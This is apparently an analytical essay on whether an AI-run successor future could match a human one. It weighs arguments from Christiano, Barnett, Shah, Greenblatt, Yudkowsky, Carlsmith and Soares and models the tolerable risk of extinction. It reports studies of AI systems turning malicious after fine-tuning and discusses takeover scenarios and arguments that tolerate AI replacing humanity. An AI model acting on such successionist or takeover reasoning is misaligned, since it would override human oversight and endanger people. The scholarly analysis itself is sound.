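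Ruthless civilisations would spoil the arrangement by keeping their own worlds and accepting new ones. Suppose there are 100 generous civilisations and 100 ruthless ones. If the generous ones give their worlds to civilisations at random, about 50 of their 100 worlds go to ruthless ones. Christiano proposes testing the simulated civilisation first and releasing it only if it would do the same for another. Generous civilisations would then hold all 100 worlds, compared with the 90 left after the gamble. If one civilisation in ten passes the test, finding one that does takes about ten attempts.

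A civilisation might refuse to give away its world because it gains nothing by doing so. But it can't be sure that it is the one running the test. It might be a simulation whose makers are testing its generosity, in which case agreeing is how it gets out of the simulation.

Christiano warns that this part of the essay is insane, and his readers found further problems. Handing over to a civilisation that would hand over to anybody is no better than choosing at random, so the test has to check whether the simulated aliens would run a similar test themselves. The aliens might also realise they were being tested and pretend to be kind. A full simulation would need at least as much computing power as the aliens themselves use, so their makers would have to judge them from a partial one.

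Even if the argument works, it favours successors with a history like ours. Christiano doubts that small differences, such as planets that are 10 per cent smaller, would matter morally. A language model trained for a few months on text from the internet differs from us much more than that. He also thinks aligned AI would be better than an AI that is probably a good successor, because aligned AI would let people keep thinking before they do anything irreversible. He wants research on good successors as a plan B in case alignment proves too hard.

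### Barnett's three outlooks

Matthew Barnett, who warned against discriminating against silicon minds, views unaligned AI more favorably. In 2024 he asked how valuable alignment work is under three moral outlooks.

Total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible and don't mind who has it. Alignment makes an AI's preferences more like ours, but Barnett expects AI systems to satisfy their preferences whether or not they resemble ours. He sees no reason why a person's wish for a luxury watch should count for more than an AI's wish for a paperclip, if both would enjoy getting what they want. He concludes that alignment is plausibly about neutral for total utilitarians, which would put s near 1.

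Barnett concedes that aligned AI might be more inclined to fill the universe with happy beings, since some humans want that. But few humans are total utilitarians. Most of the animals people breed are raised for food. People like to keep nature wild even though wild animals suffer, and no country has tried the drastic measures that a strict utilitarian might recommend to raise birth rates. Barnett thinks AI systems could easily be more utilitarian than humans are.

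Under the second outlook, the survival of the human species matters for its own sake. Alignment is then clearly valuable, because AI systems that share human preferences will share the wish not to die. Barnett rejects this outlook as speciesist. He points out that it could justify delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years, and so letting billions of people die, to cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Those deaths would be a great loss, but people can care about the species without putting it above everything else.

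The third outlook is concern for people who are alive now or soon will be. On this view, alignment is valuable because AI systems that share our preferences would keep us alive and make our lives better. Barnett finds this outlook and total utilitarianism the most compelling, and thinks concern for living people also counts against long delays in building AI.

His conclusion about total utilitarianism is the controversial one. It depends on whether unaligned AI would be conscious and what it would do with its resources.

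### Would unaligned AI be conscious?

Barnett's main evidence that machines could be conscious is the octopus. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor, something like a simple flatworm, more than 500 million years ago, yet many people think both are conscious. If consciousness evolved separately at least twice, it is probably not an unlikely accident. Barnett also notes that leading theories of consciousness contain little about biology. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its parts at once, and a computer could do something similar. He also expects AI systems to face some of the pressures that animals faced, especially if they control robots in the physical world.

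This is a better argument than the e/acc founders' claim that competition would eliminate minds without experiences. But Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who replied to Barnett, pointed out that octopuses and humans are both products of evolution. Animals have to learn and act with the same brain, so an animal that burns its paw needs to feel pain at the time. Engineers usually train a language model by gradient descent, in which an outside procedure measures the model's errors and adjusts its connections. The model never receives that measurement as an input, so it isn't clear that it would need anything like pain. Shah put the chance that something like this explains pleasure and pain at perhaps 20 per cent, and called the number very made-up.

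Another reader thought much of the disagreement comes from how people picture intelligence. Some think of it as only the ability to achieve goals, and of joy, curiosity and friendship as things humans happen to aim at. On that view, an AI could be intelligent without any of these, and we can learn little about machines from the octopus.

Even if unaligned AI is conscious, its life may not be pleasant. One of Christiano's readers argued that a superintelligence indifferent to suffering might build enormous numbers of workers that feel pain, if pain was an efficient way to guide them. Humans at least have some sympathy that would lead them to object. Such suffering could make s negative, so consciousness is a poor guide to whether the future would go well.

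### Making good things on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, told Barnett that he had neglected the main source of value. Greenblatt expects nearly all value to come from people or AI systems trying to create good lives, and very little from the experiences of AI systems doing ordinary work. Similarly, a busy restaurant kitchen contains some happiness, but someone trying to create happiness would do better to hold a party.

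An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose the future has 1,000 units of resources. Each unit spent on ordinary work and consumption produces 1 unit of value, through the experiences of the minds involved, while each unit deliberately spent on creating good lives produces 100. In a human-led future, people spend 5 per cent of resources on creating good lives, so the total value is 950 + (50 × 100) = 5,950. We don't know what unaligned AI systems would want, so suppose there is a one in ten chance that they would spend the same share on creating good lives, and that otherwise they would spend nothing on it. The expected value of the AI-run future is then (0.1 × 5,950) + (0.9 × 1,000) = 1,495, and s is about 0.25.

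| Assumption | Human-led future | Unaligned AI | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5,950 | 1,495 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary work and consumption produce no value | 5,000 | 500 | 0.10 |
| Deliberate spending is only twice as good as ordinary spending | 1,050 | 1,005 | 0.96 |
| AI systems are certain to spend 10 per cent deliberately | 5,950 | 10,900 | 1.83 |

Barnett's conclusion follows if most good experiences are by-products of other activities, or if AI systems are as likely as humans to create them on purpose. Greenblatt's follows if deliberate effort creates many more good experiences than other activities do, and humans are more likely than AI systems to make that effort.

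Greenblatt gave some reasons to expect humans to put a good deal of effort into altruism. Very rich people already devote large parts of their fortunes to what they say is altruism. People might also trade. Suppose 90 per cent of wealth belongs to people who want status and spend it on beautiful land on Earth or the most impressive stars. The owners of the other 10 per cent could then buy most of the computing power cheaply, because hardly anyone else would be bidding for it.

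Shah used a toy model to show why unknown values are a problem. The model has a million sets of values that all use ordinary human moral concepts, and one of them is yours. Humanity holds 1,000 of these sets, including yours, and weights them equally, so your values get a thousandth of the weight in a human-led future. Unaligned AI holds some number of sets drawn at random. If it holds 100, there is a one in ten thousand chance that yours is among them, in which case your values get a hundredth of the weight. Their expected share is therefore one in a million, and it is the same however many sets the AI holds. A human-led future looks a thousand times better to you simply because you already know that one human agrees with you.

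Barnett rejects the model's assumption that an AI's values are a random draw. He thinks wanting to create good experiences is a fairly simple aim that many conscious beings would arrive at on their own. Shah answered that humans care about creating good experiences partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and that an AI may lack one or more of these.

Barnett also objected that a utilitarian should value an AI's selfish spending, because happiness it creates for itself counts as much as happiness it creates for another AI. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, so a selfish future would probably contain far fewer happy lives. He also suspects that current training methods produce AI systems that want certain outcomes in the world rather than certain experiences for themselves.

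When Barnett pressed him, Greenblatt guessed that, by his own values, a future run by other humans would be 5 to 20 times less valuable than the best one, and a future run by unaligned AI would be 20 to 100 times less valuable. The lower figures give an s of a quarter, and the higher ones a fifth. This is close to Christiano's 25 per cent, but both estimates are offhand guesses by people in the same small field, not independent measurements.

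His figures also show how little confidence he had in humans. His preference for them depends on the belief that thoughtful people will agree much more after long reflection than they do now. Barnett called this wishful, and complained that effective altruists credit humans with virtues that nobody has checked against how they behave. The complaint is fair, since large parts of the world have been rich for decades and their people still disagree widely. But nobody has checked the virtues of unaligned AI either, and we can't put off the choice until we have evidence that we would get only once such an AI was in charge.

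One reader argued, much as Kulveit does, that a utilitarian should keep humans in charge for now because humans can still hand control to AI later. Barnett replied that delay is not neutral, because everyone alive today would die of old age and a new generation with its own values would replace them. Greenblatt added that keeping the option open is useful only if the people who hold it are likely to use it well. The option still has some value if there is a fair chance they will.

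### What sort of AI counts as unaligned?

Late in the discussion, Barnett and Shah found that they had been imagining different kinds of AI. Barnett meant an AI that doesn't share the exact preferences of its maker or user. He expected companies to keep training it to be docile and pleasant, because nobody would buy it otherwise. Employees are unaligned in this sense, since they would stop coming to work if they weren't paid, but most of them are decent. Shah thought this sounded like a world where alignment had mostly succeeded. Each could be right about s for the kind of AI they had in mind.

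Evidence from 2025 partly supports both views. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. It did not become malicious when the examples showed someone asking for flawed code to use in a security class. The training had apparently taught it to act like a kind of villain found in human writing. This supports Barnett's view that an AI trained on human text will have human concepts of good and bad. But the result does not show that the AI will act on the good ones, and a human kind of villain could be worse than a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips.

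Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Presumably no one at OpenAI intended this. The result is weak evidence of a settled value, since a model forced to choose may answer differently when the question changes slightly. But it suggests that training can give a model tendencies that its makers didn't plan and don't know about.

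An experiment by the AI company Anthropic comes closest to showing what an AI does when it has no task. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked to each other freely, the conversation nearly always turned to consciousness, and then often to gratitude and spiritual themes. A future filled with such conversations is more appealing than one filled with paperclips, but it might still be disappointing. The experiment is also weak evidence about an AI that had escaped its makers' influence, because Anthropic had trained Claude to be kind. None of these experiments involved a system with the power to do whatever it liked.

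### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that even an AI with nearly human values would probably waste the universe. He argues that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith collects some of Yudkowsky's examples in an essay that examines this claim. An AI might get everything right except that it doesn't mind repetition, and fill the universe with one wonderful experience replayed forever. Or it might not care about contact with reality, and put everybody into machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Or it might leave out consciousness, and build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

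These examples assume that the ingredients of a good future multiply instead of adding up. Suppose there are ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1, and an AI scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth. The future is worth 0.9 if value is the average of the scores, but 0 if it is their product. An AI that scores 0.8 on all ten gets 0.8 as an average but only about 0.11 as a product. Multiplication seems right for consciousness, since nothing can go well for anyone if nobody feels anything, but wrong for boredom. A universe of one joy repeated endlessly would be a sad waste, but most people would still choose it over an empty one.

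Yudkowsky's other argument is that a slightly wrong goal can match the right one in ordinary situations but diverge from it when a powerful system searches through every possible arrangement of matter. Our ancestors, for example, did well by eating the sweetest fruit they could find, because sweetness was a good sign of nourishment. Confectioners can now make foods that are much sweeter than any fruit and bad for us. Researchers call this problem extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

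Carlsmith borrows an analogy for this problem from Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share the stations between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so any of them will do for a trip between those two. After West Oakland, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, nearly every moral system tells you in daily life to give to charity and not to rob the poor, but taken to extremes, one recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin and another singing hymns forever.

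Yudkowsky thinks greater competence wouldn't give an AI better goals, because acting on false beliefs leads to failures that reveal the error, but an agent can achieve a bad goal without any such failure. An engineer with wrong beliefs about steel will see her bridge fall down, but one who wants to build a bridge to nowhere can build it successfully.

But Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive. He notes Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular ways for values to be slightly wrong, since an AI whose values left out consciousness would have missed something enormous. To know whether value is fragile, we would have to know when pursuing a nearly right goal leads to different results from pursuing the right one, and how different they are. And an AI might not push any single goal to its limit. People mostly don't, which is why a person with slightly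 odd values can be a good neighbour.

### Soares and the strange future

People who worry about unaligned AI need not want the future to look like us. Nate Soares, like his co-author Yudkowsky, would welcome new kinds of minds, and in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022) he even hopes for children whose goals would baffle him. But he expects that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would by default turn the reachable universe into a "valueless wasteland".

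Soares thinks a superintelligence that shares our ideals would do far better with that region than unmodified humans would. Unmodified humans would plausibly do better than a random alien species, which in his view would do better than the AI we are likely to build. He therefore disagrees with Christiano's plan B and thinks we should not try to make AI by a process more like evolution and hope for the best, though he is less sure about aliens than about AI.

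He and Rob Bensinger also graded outcomes from strong utopia, which realises at least 95 per cent of the future's potential, down to a dystopia about as bad as physics allows. Consciousness alone wouldn't satisfy him, since a future full of conscious beings counts only as "Conscious Meh" if it is no worse than an empty universe but their lives are not as good as a fairly happy person's today.

His later post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) argues that a taste for strange and varied minds is itself a value, and that an AI will have it only if something gives it that value. A person can love the idea of alien music and still expect an AI to make none. This is correct, and it answers anyone who thinks open-mindedness requires us to leave AI to its own devices. It doesn't settle how likely an AI is to acquire that value from training.

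In the comments, Christiano agreed that the values don't arise automatically but disputed that an AI would therefore kill everyone. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them, and he thought an AI might well do the same. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. Soares answered that caring a little can still go wrong. Given five dollars to help some fish, he would spend it on teaching them the meaning of friendship, which isn't what the fish want. Another reader asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of cruelty.

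Whichever of them is right, the future as a whole could be good or bad regardless of humanity's fate. Suppose an AI controls a billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each and leaves us a trillionth of them. We would receive 100 million stars, more than we could visit in a very long time. Our descendants could be happy for billions of years, but s would still depend almost entirely on what the AI did with the rest.

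Christiano also thought that Soares had not engaged with what Robin Hanson and Richard Sutton believe. By his account, they accept that AI systems will probably have different goals from ours, and that we might prefer the universe to go our way. But they think we shouldn't make huge sacrifices, or keep AI systems as slaves forever, to ensure that it does. They argue that our ancestors also lost control of the future to us, whose values differ from theirs, and that we are glad of it. They would add that a universe of identical paperclips is a misleading example, because real AI civilisations would be more interesting.

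### Would the same argument condemn our descendants?

Carlsmith takes Hanson's challenge further. If small differences in values become disastrous under extreme optimisation, then other humans look dangerous too. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repeated bliss, or with a life inside an experience machine, and by Yudkowsky's standard they would ruin the future. Two people who both want to fill the universe with pleasure might disagree slightly about what pleasure is, and each would then regard the other's universe as waste.

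Carlsmith says nobody has properly defended the convenient empirical claim that people could come to agree if they thought for long enough. Soares predicts that the first AI minds will have a tangle of conflicting drives, and that their final values will depend on accidents in how they resolve the conflicts. Human minds have conflicting drives too. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that a person should trust only their present self, since reading a book or falling in love could change their values by next year.

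Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks plenty of humans would create a future much better than one full of paperclips. People have similar bodies, families and upbringings, so their values should be closer to each other's than to an AI's. Shah made the same reply when Barnett asked him whether the next generation of humans was as alarming as unaligned AI. Barnett had pointed out that utilitarianism barely existed as a moral theory 500 years ago, so our descendants may find our morals as odd as we find those of the Middle Ages. Shah said a generation devoted to war and slavery would worry him, but he expected to have more in common with future humans than with machines.

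Carlsmith argues that much of the problem comes from imagining anyone in complete control. Laws, rivals and elections prevent people from gaining that much power, so we have never had to find out what our neighbours would do with it. He therefore sees alignment as partly a problem about the balance of power. But he warns that many competing AI systems might be no better than one if none of them values what we value, and that people need some power of their own to have a place in any bargain.

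A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that the argument still goes too far. If adding powerful beings with different values to the world were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too, yet few people would be better off on an Earth with 800 million inhabitants instead of eight billion. He thought that living alongside tens of billions of AI systems of roughly human ability could be fine for the same reason, provided they were not warlike and didn't band together against us. But children spend about twenty years learning to live with everyone else before they have any power, whereas billions of AI systems could arrive within a few years, already more capable than the people who are supposed to teach them.

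## How indifference to human survival changes the risk that seems tolerable

People who disagree about how much an AI-run future would be worth should also disagree about how much risk of it to accept. A small model shows how large the difference can be. In the model, a good human-led future is worth 1 and an empty universe is worth 0. If companies build advanced AI, it replaces humanity with probability p, leaving a future worth s, the successor value, and otherwise the good human-led future follows. If nobody builds advanced AI, the future is worth b.

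On average, building is then worth:

(1 − p) + p × s

Building is better than refusing if this comes to more than b, which happens when p is below:

(1 − b) / (1 − s)

The tolerable risk is what people would gain from AI if all went well, divided by what they would lose if AI replaced them. This formula applies only while s, the value of a successor future, is below b, the value of a future without AI. Otherwise, building AI looks worthwhile even when succession is certain.

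Suppose a future without advanced AI would be worth a tenth less than a good future with it, so that b is 0.9. Someone more content with a world without AI might put b at 0.99.

| What the person expects from AI successors | s | Tolerable risk if b = 0.9 | Tolerable risk if b = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering as bad as the good future is good | −1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Lifeless factories | 0 | 10% | 1% |
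| A civilisation half as good as a human-led one | 0.5 | 20% | 2% |
| A civilisation nearly as good as a human-led one | 0.9 | No limit | 10% |

Nobody has measured b or s, so these values are only illustrations, but as s increases, the tolerable risk rises slowly at first and then very fast. With b at 0.9, raising s from 0 to 0.3 takes the tolerable risk from 10 to about 14 per cent, while raising s from 0.5 to 0.8 takes the risk from 20 to 50 per cent. Paul Christiano's guess of 0.25 for s gives about 13 per cent, so someone who agrees with him should be only slightly more willing to gamble than someone who expects lifeless factories.

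The value of b matters just as much. Someone who thinks people will never cure ageing or reach other stars without AI might put b at 0.1, and would then accept a 90 per cent risk of succession even if they expected the successors' future to be worthless. A high tolerance for risk is therefore poor evidence of indifference to human survival.

The model also leaves out rights and consent, which many people would consider the main objections to succession. If s is 1, the model counts no loss when an AI kills everyone. Including the deaths as lost welfare barely changes the result, because eight billion lives are less than 0.01% of the 100 trillion in the longtermist sum. Someone who thinks a company must not risk people's lives without their consent has to add that as a separate rule.

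### Building later

For most people who want to slow AI down, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the choice is between building now and building later. Waiting pays when:

(cut in p) × (1 − s) > cost of waiting

Suppose ten more years of safety research would cut the chance that AI replaces humanity from 20 to 15 per cent. Let s be the value of a future in which that happens, as a fraction of the value of a good human future. If s is 0, the reduction is worth a twentieth of a good human future. If s is 0.5, it is worth half as much. If s is 1, it is worth nothing, because replacement is no longer a loss.

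How much we lose by waiting depends on how long the future is. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with the energy of stars going unused. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. If computers around each star performed 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind took 10^17, they could run 10^38 minds at once. Each century of delay then loses about 10^38 possible lives, or 10^29 a second. Even if only biological people count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

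Bostrom concluded from these numbers that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should put reducing existential risk ahead of building as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of space settlement only by years or decades. Such a delay loses a tiny part of the future, but an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years.

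That figure assumes that the catastrophe leaves nothing of value. If it leaves a successor future instead, the acceptable delay is ten million years multiplied by (1 − s). The delay is five million years when s is 0.5, 100,000 years when s is 0.99, and zero when s is 1. For a one-point cut in risk to justify a delay of only ten years, a longtermist would have to set s at 0.999999.

Someone who sets b at 0.9 and s at 0.99 would rather let AI replace humanity for certain than do without AI forever, but would also wait 100,000 years to make succession one percentage point less likely. This combination is odd but consistent, because doing without AI forever loses a tenth of the future's value, while waiting 100,000 years loses only a ten-thousandth of a billion-year future.

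If s is 1.01, the conclusion reverses, and making succession one percentage point less likely is as bad as 100,000 years of delay. Nobody could tell an s of 0.99 from one of 1.01, yet a person with the lower value would be very patient, while a person with the higher value would want AI to take over as soon as possible. The calculation is therefore a poor way to settle the matter for anyone who thinks AI successors would be about as good as us.

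It also assumes that the delay lowers the risk. If a ban only moves the work to a country with less careful engineers, people lose the time without becoming any safer.

### Tolerance without indifference

Many people want to build AI quickly because, like Yann LeCun, they think p is small. Such a person may have the same b and s as someone who wants a worldwide ban. If both put b at 0.9 and s at 0, neither would tolerate a risk above 10 per cent. If one thinks the risk is 1 per cent and the other thinks it is 30 per cent, only the first will want to build. Evidence about p could lead them to agree, but it would make no difference to a successionist who puts s at 1.

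Others care mainly about people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, human extinction is bad because it harms the people who die, not because it prevents future lives. Bostrom considered this view in 2003 and found that it weakens the case for putting safety first. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He called that a large disaster, but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease.

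He added that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, perhaps gaining billions of years of experience. He thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 per cent. The benefits could be so large that both safety and speed matter enormously, because anyone who dies in a catastrophe or of old age before the technology arrives gets none of them. He concluded that somebody who wants to maximise total wellbeing should always choose safety over speed, but somebody with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age.

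This concern can also make safety research less useful than it seems. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Suppose a company will launch a system once the risk is below 10 per cent, and the risk is now 30 per cent. A safety technique that cuts it to 9 per cent will lead the company to launch at once. Without it, the company might have waited several years for a method that cut the risk to 1 per cent.

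### How much is extra wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated how large a one-off risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. He assumed that AI would raise consumption growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, but might kill everyone on the day people adopted it. Economists estimate from what people pay to avoid danger that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their average annual consumption, and Jones used that ratio. He gave AI successors no value, so his cut-off is the tolerable risk when s is 0.

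How much risk seems tolerable depends mostly on γ, a number that describes how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as you get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of your consumption improves your life by the same amount, however rich you are. If γ is 2, each doubling helps half as much as the one before. If γ is 3, the benefit falls even faster.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
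|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In Jones's model, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent when γ is 2. An average American's life today then scores 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7, so infinite wealth adds at most a seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent would eventually bring people much of that gain anyway, and with the other numbers Jones chose, that growth is worth half of it. This leaves half of a seventh, or about 7.1 per cent.

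Longer life is different because it is the same kind of good that people would be risking. If AI cut the yearly chance of dying from 1 to 0.5 per cent, life expectancy in the model would rise from 100 to 200 years. People might reasonably take a substantial risk of losing the 100 years they already expect in order to gain another 100.

In a simpler version of Jones's model, the risk continues for as long as people use the AI. With γ at 1 and a risk of 1 per cent a year, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes everyone 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, it is best never to start. Jones admitted that he made up both risk figures, so his model can't be used to decide whether to build AI, but it does show how much the answer changes when the risk doubles.

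One of his results looks like bad news for longtermists. When he put much more weight on the future and assumed that AI would halve the death rate, the cut-off with infinite wealth rose above 90 per cent even if γ was 3. He explained this with a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population eventually doubles. Someone who counts all those lives equally would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent to achieve that doubling.

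In Jones's model, people can choose only once whether to accept AI, and if they refuse they never get the longer lives it could bring. A longtermist who could wait 50 years for a safer AI would get nearly all the benefit at much less risk. Jones acknowledged that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. He also noted that his model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, although many people feel that extinction is worse. Longtermists share that view because a world that has lost a tenth of its people can recover.

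A reader quoted in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, complained that the model ignores the true arguments against extinction and so massively overvalues options that risk it. Another reader linked Jones's cut-off to what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge. The comparison fits only in part, because Faust risked only his own soul and extinction would affect everyone.

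A person who would accept a 5 per cent risk to get advanced AI should still be willing to pay a great deal to make it 4 per cent. In a follow-up paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) noted that the usual value of a life implies that avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If that risk is spread over twenty years, spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on reducing it could make sense, provided the spending is effective. In most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year was worthwhile even when he gave no weight to future generations.

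### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the person-affecting view and asks when living people should want superintelligence. Some critics compare building it to Russian roulette, but he prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe for living people either. The paper sets aside future generations and the moral status of digital minds, so it doesn't support the idea that AI successors would be a good replacement for us.

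In the simplest version, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, so that only about 0.07 per cent of people die each year. That implies an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, it still lengthens the average life when:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true if p is below about 97 per cent. In the model of tolerable risk, Bostrom's assumptions correspond to s = 0 and b = 40/1,400, or about 0.03. The result does not depend on indifference to who inherits the universe. The tolerable risk is high because everyone now alive is going to die, and he assumes superintelligence could postpone their deaths by more than a thousand years.

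If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three. If people are impatient and value each year 3 per cent less than the year before, most of the extra centuries count for little, and the cut-off on his other assumptions falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. He also notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so they may value a thousand extra years at much less than 25 times the value of 40.

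The more realistic question is how long to wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for different starting risks and different speeds of safety research. These are some of the results when people don't discount the future:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
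| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the starting risk is 20 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, a year of waiting lowers it by about two percentage points, to 18 per cent. But about 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of survival by about two points. These effects nearly cancel out, so the best delay is short. If the starting risk is 50 per cent, a year's research removes about five points while deaths during the wait offset little more than one, so the best delay is much longer.

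Researchers will probably learn most about safety once they have the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore suggests moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing before releasing it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his examples the pause lasts from a few months to a few years, though sometimes longer if the risk is very high.

He is much less confident about how governments would carry out a pause. It could come too early, push the work into secret military projects, or require surveillance that outlasts its purpose. He also worries that a temporary ban would become permanent. Some of these are reasons to design a pause carefully. He says his calculations don't by themselves support any particular policy.

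Even people who care only about their own lives should want different launch dates for advanced AI. A healthy teenager can wait twenty years for a safer system, but someone of 85 can't. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor would make the best date earlier. The date would move later if ordinary medicine could slow ageing. He imagines a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. People would then lose about as much life by waiting 50 years for safer AI as they do now by waiting less than ten.

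Critics objected both to the paper's assumptions and to how other people would use it. In a footnote, p can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone does. A launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people could then still raise average life expectancy, because 3 per cent of people living 1,400 years gives an average of 42. One reader called the paper a list of justifications for the small group who would accept such a deal. The 97 per cent figure is only the point at which the average stops rising, and the later versions allow for the diminishing value of extra years. But the example is a good reason not to use average life expectancy to judge what anyone may do to other people.

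In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison in support of acceleration and forget the assumptions. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and so is worth studying separately. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means the paper can't show that superintelligence should arrive soon, all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 and worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65, read the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and called accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

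### Does the case for delay favour the human species?

Longtermists who want to slow AI down often rely on *Astronomical Waste*. In 2025 Matthew Barnett objected that civilisation could continue after an AI takeover, so the astronomical number of future lives might still exist. He concluded that the usual case for delay depends on a hidden, non-utilitarian preference for the human species as a category.

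Barnett compared the replacement of humans by AI with the ordinary passing of generations, which also replaces everyone now alive. He thought it would be a disaster for living people if AI killed them, but he saw no obvious reason why the AIs should be worth less because they weren't biological. He suggested replacing "human values" in the usual arguments with "North American values" to see whether the arguments still sounded impartial.

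Barnett accepted that a utilitarian could have good reasons to prefer human successors, since AI systems might feel nothing, suffer, or care less than people do about creating good lives. But he said effective altruists rarely give evidence for these claims when they argue for delay, and that many of them believe AI systems will probably be conscious.

One reader replied that it is a strong claim to say an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one, and that Barnett couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling the alternative speciesist. Barnett answered that an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse, and that people should suspend judgment.

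But suspending judgment doesn't make s exactly 1. Suppose someone thinks the successors' future has a 50% chance of being worthless and a 50% chance of being one and a half times as good as ours. Then s averages 0.75, which on Bostrom's figures still justifies a delay of two and a half million years for a one-point cut in risk. For s to average 1, the better future would have to be twice as good as ours. Barnett may believe that, but it is a substantial claim and not a neutral starting point.

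Like Rohin Shah, another reader expected to have more in common with future humans than with AI systems. He added that people alive now have obligations to past and near-future generations, and have no right to trade away the next generation's influence. Barnett replied that AI systems won't be random strangers, because companies will train them on human writing. He also said that an impartial utilitarian isn't entitled to judge a civilisation by whether it shares his own tastes.

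Barnett is right that *Astronomical Waste* alone doesn't show that a takeover is as bad as an empty universe, so a longtermist has to say why s is below 1. But s doesn't have to be much below 1, and the reason may be the AI systems' values rather than their species. It is harder to know what most people who make the argument have in mind, and Barnett presented his account as an impression from discussions and posts.

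He also used a thought experiment to suggest that most people don't put the survival of the species first. In one future, everyone alive enjoys another hundred years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two miserable years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. Barnett expected most people to choose the first future, although it ends in human extinction. He is probably right, but the people choosing would also live far better in the first future. People who would let the species end to avoid a miserable life and a painful death might still make large sacrifices to save it.

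His other argument concerns people now alive. Suppose AI has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people will die in each of those years. If AI could have saved them all, the pause would let 680 million people die, or 8.3 per cent of the world's population, to lower the risk by 1 percentage point. For this group, the pause would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points a year.

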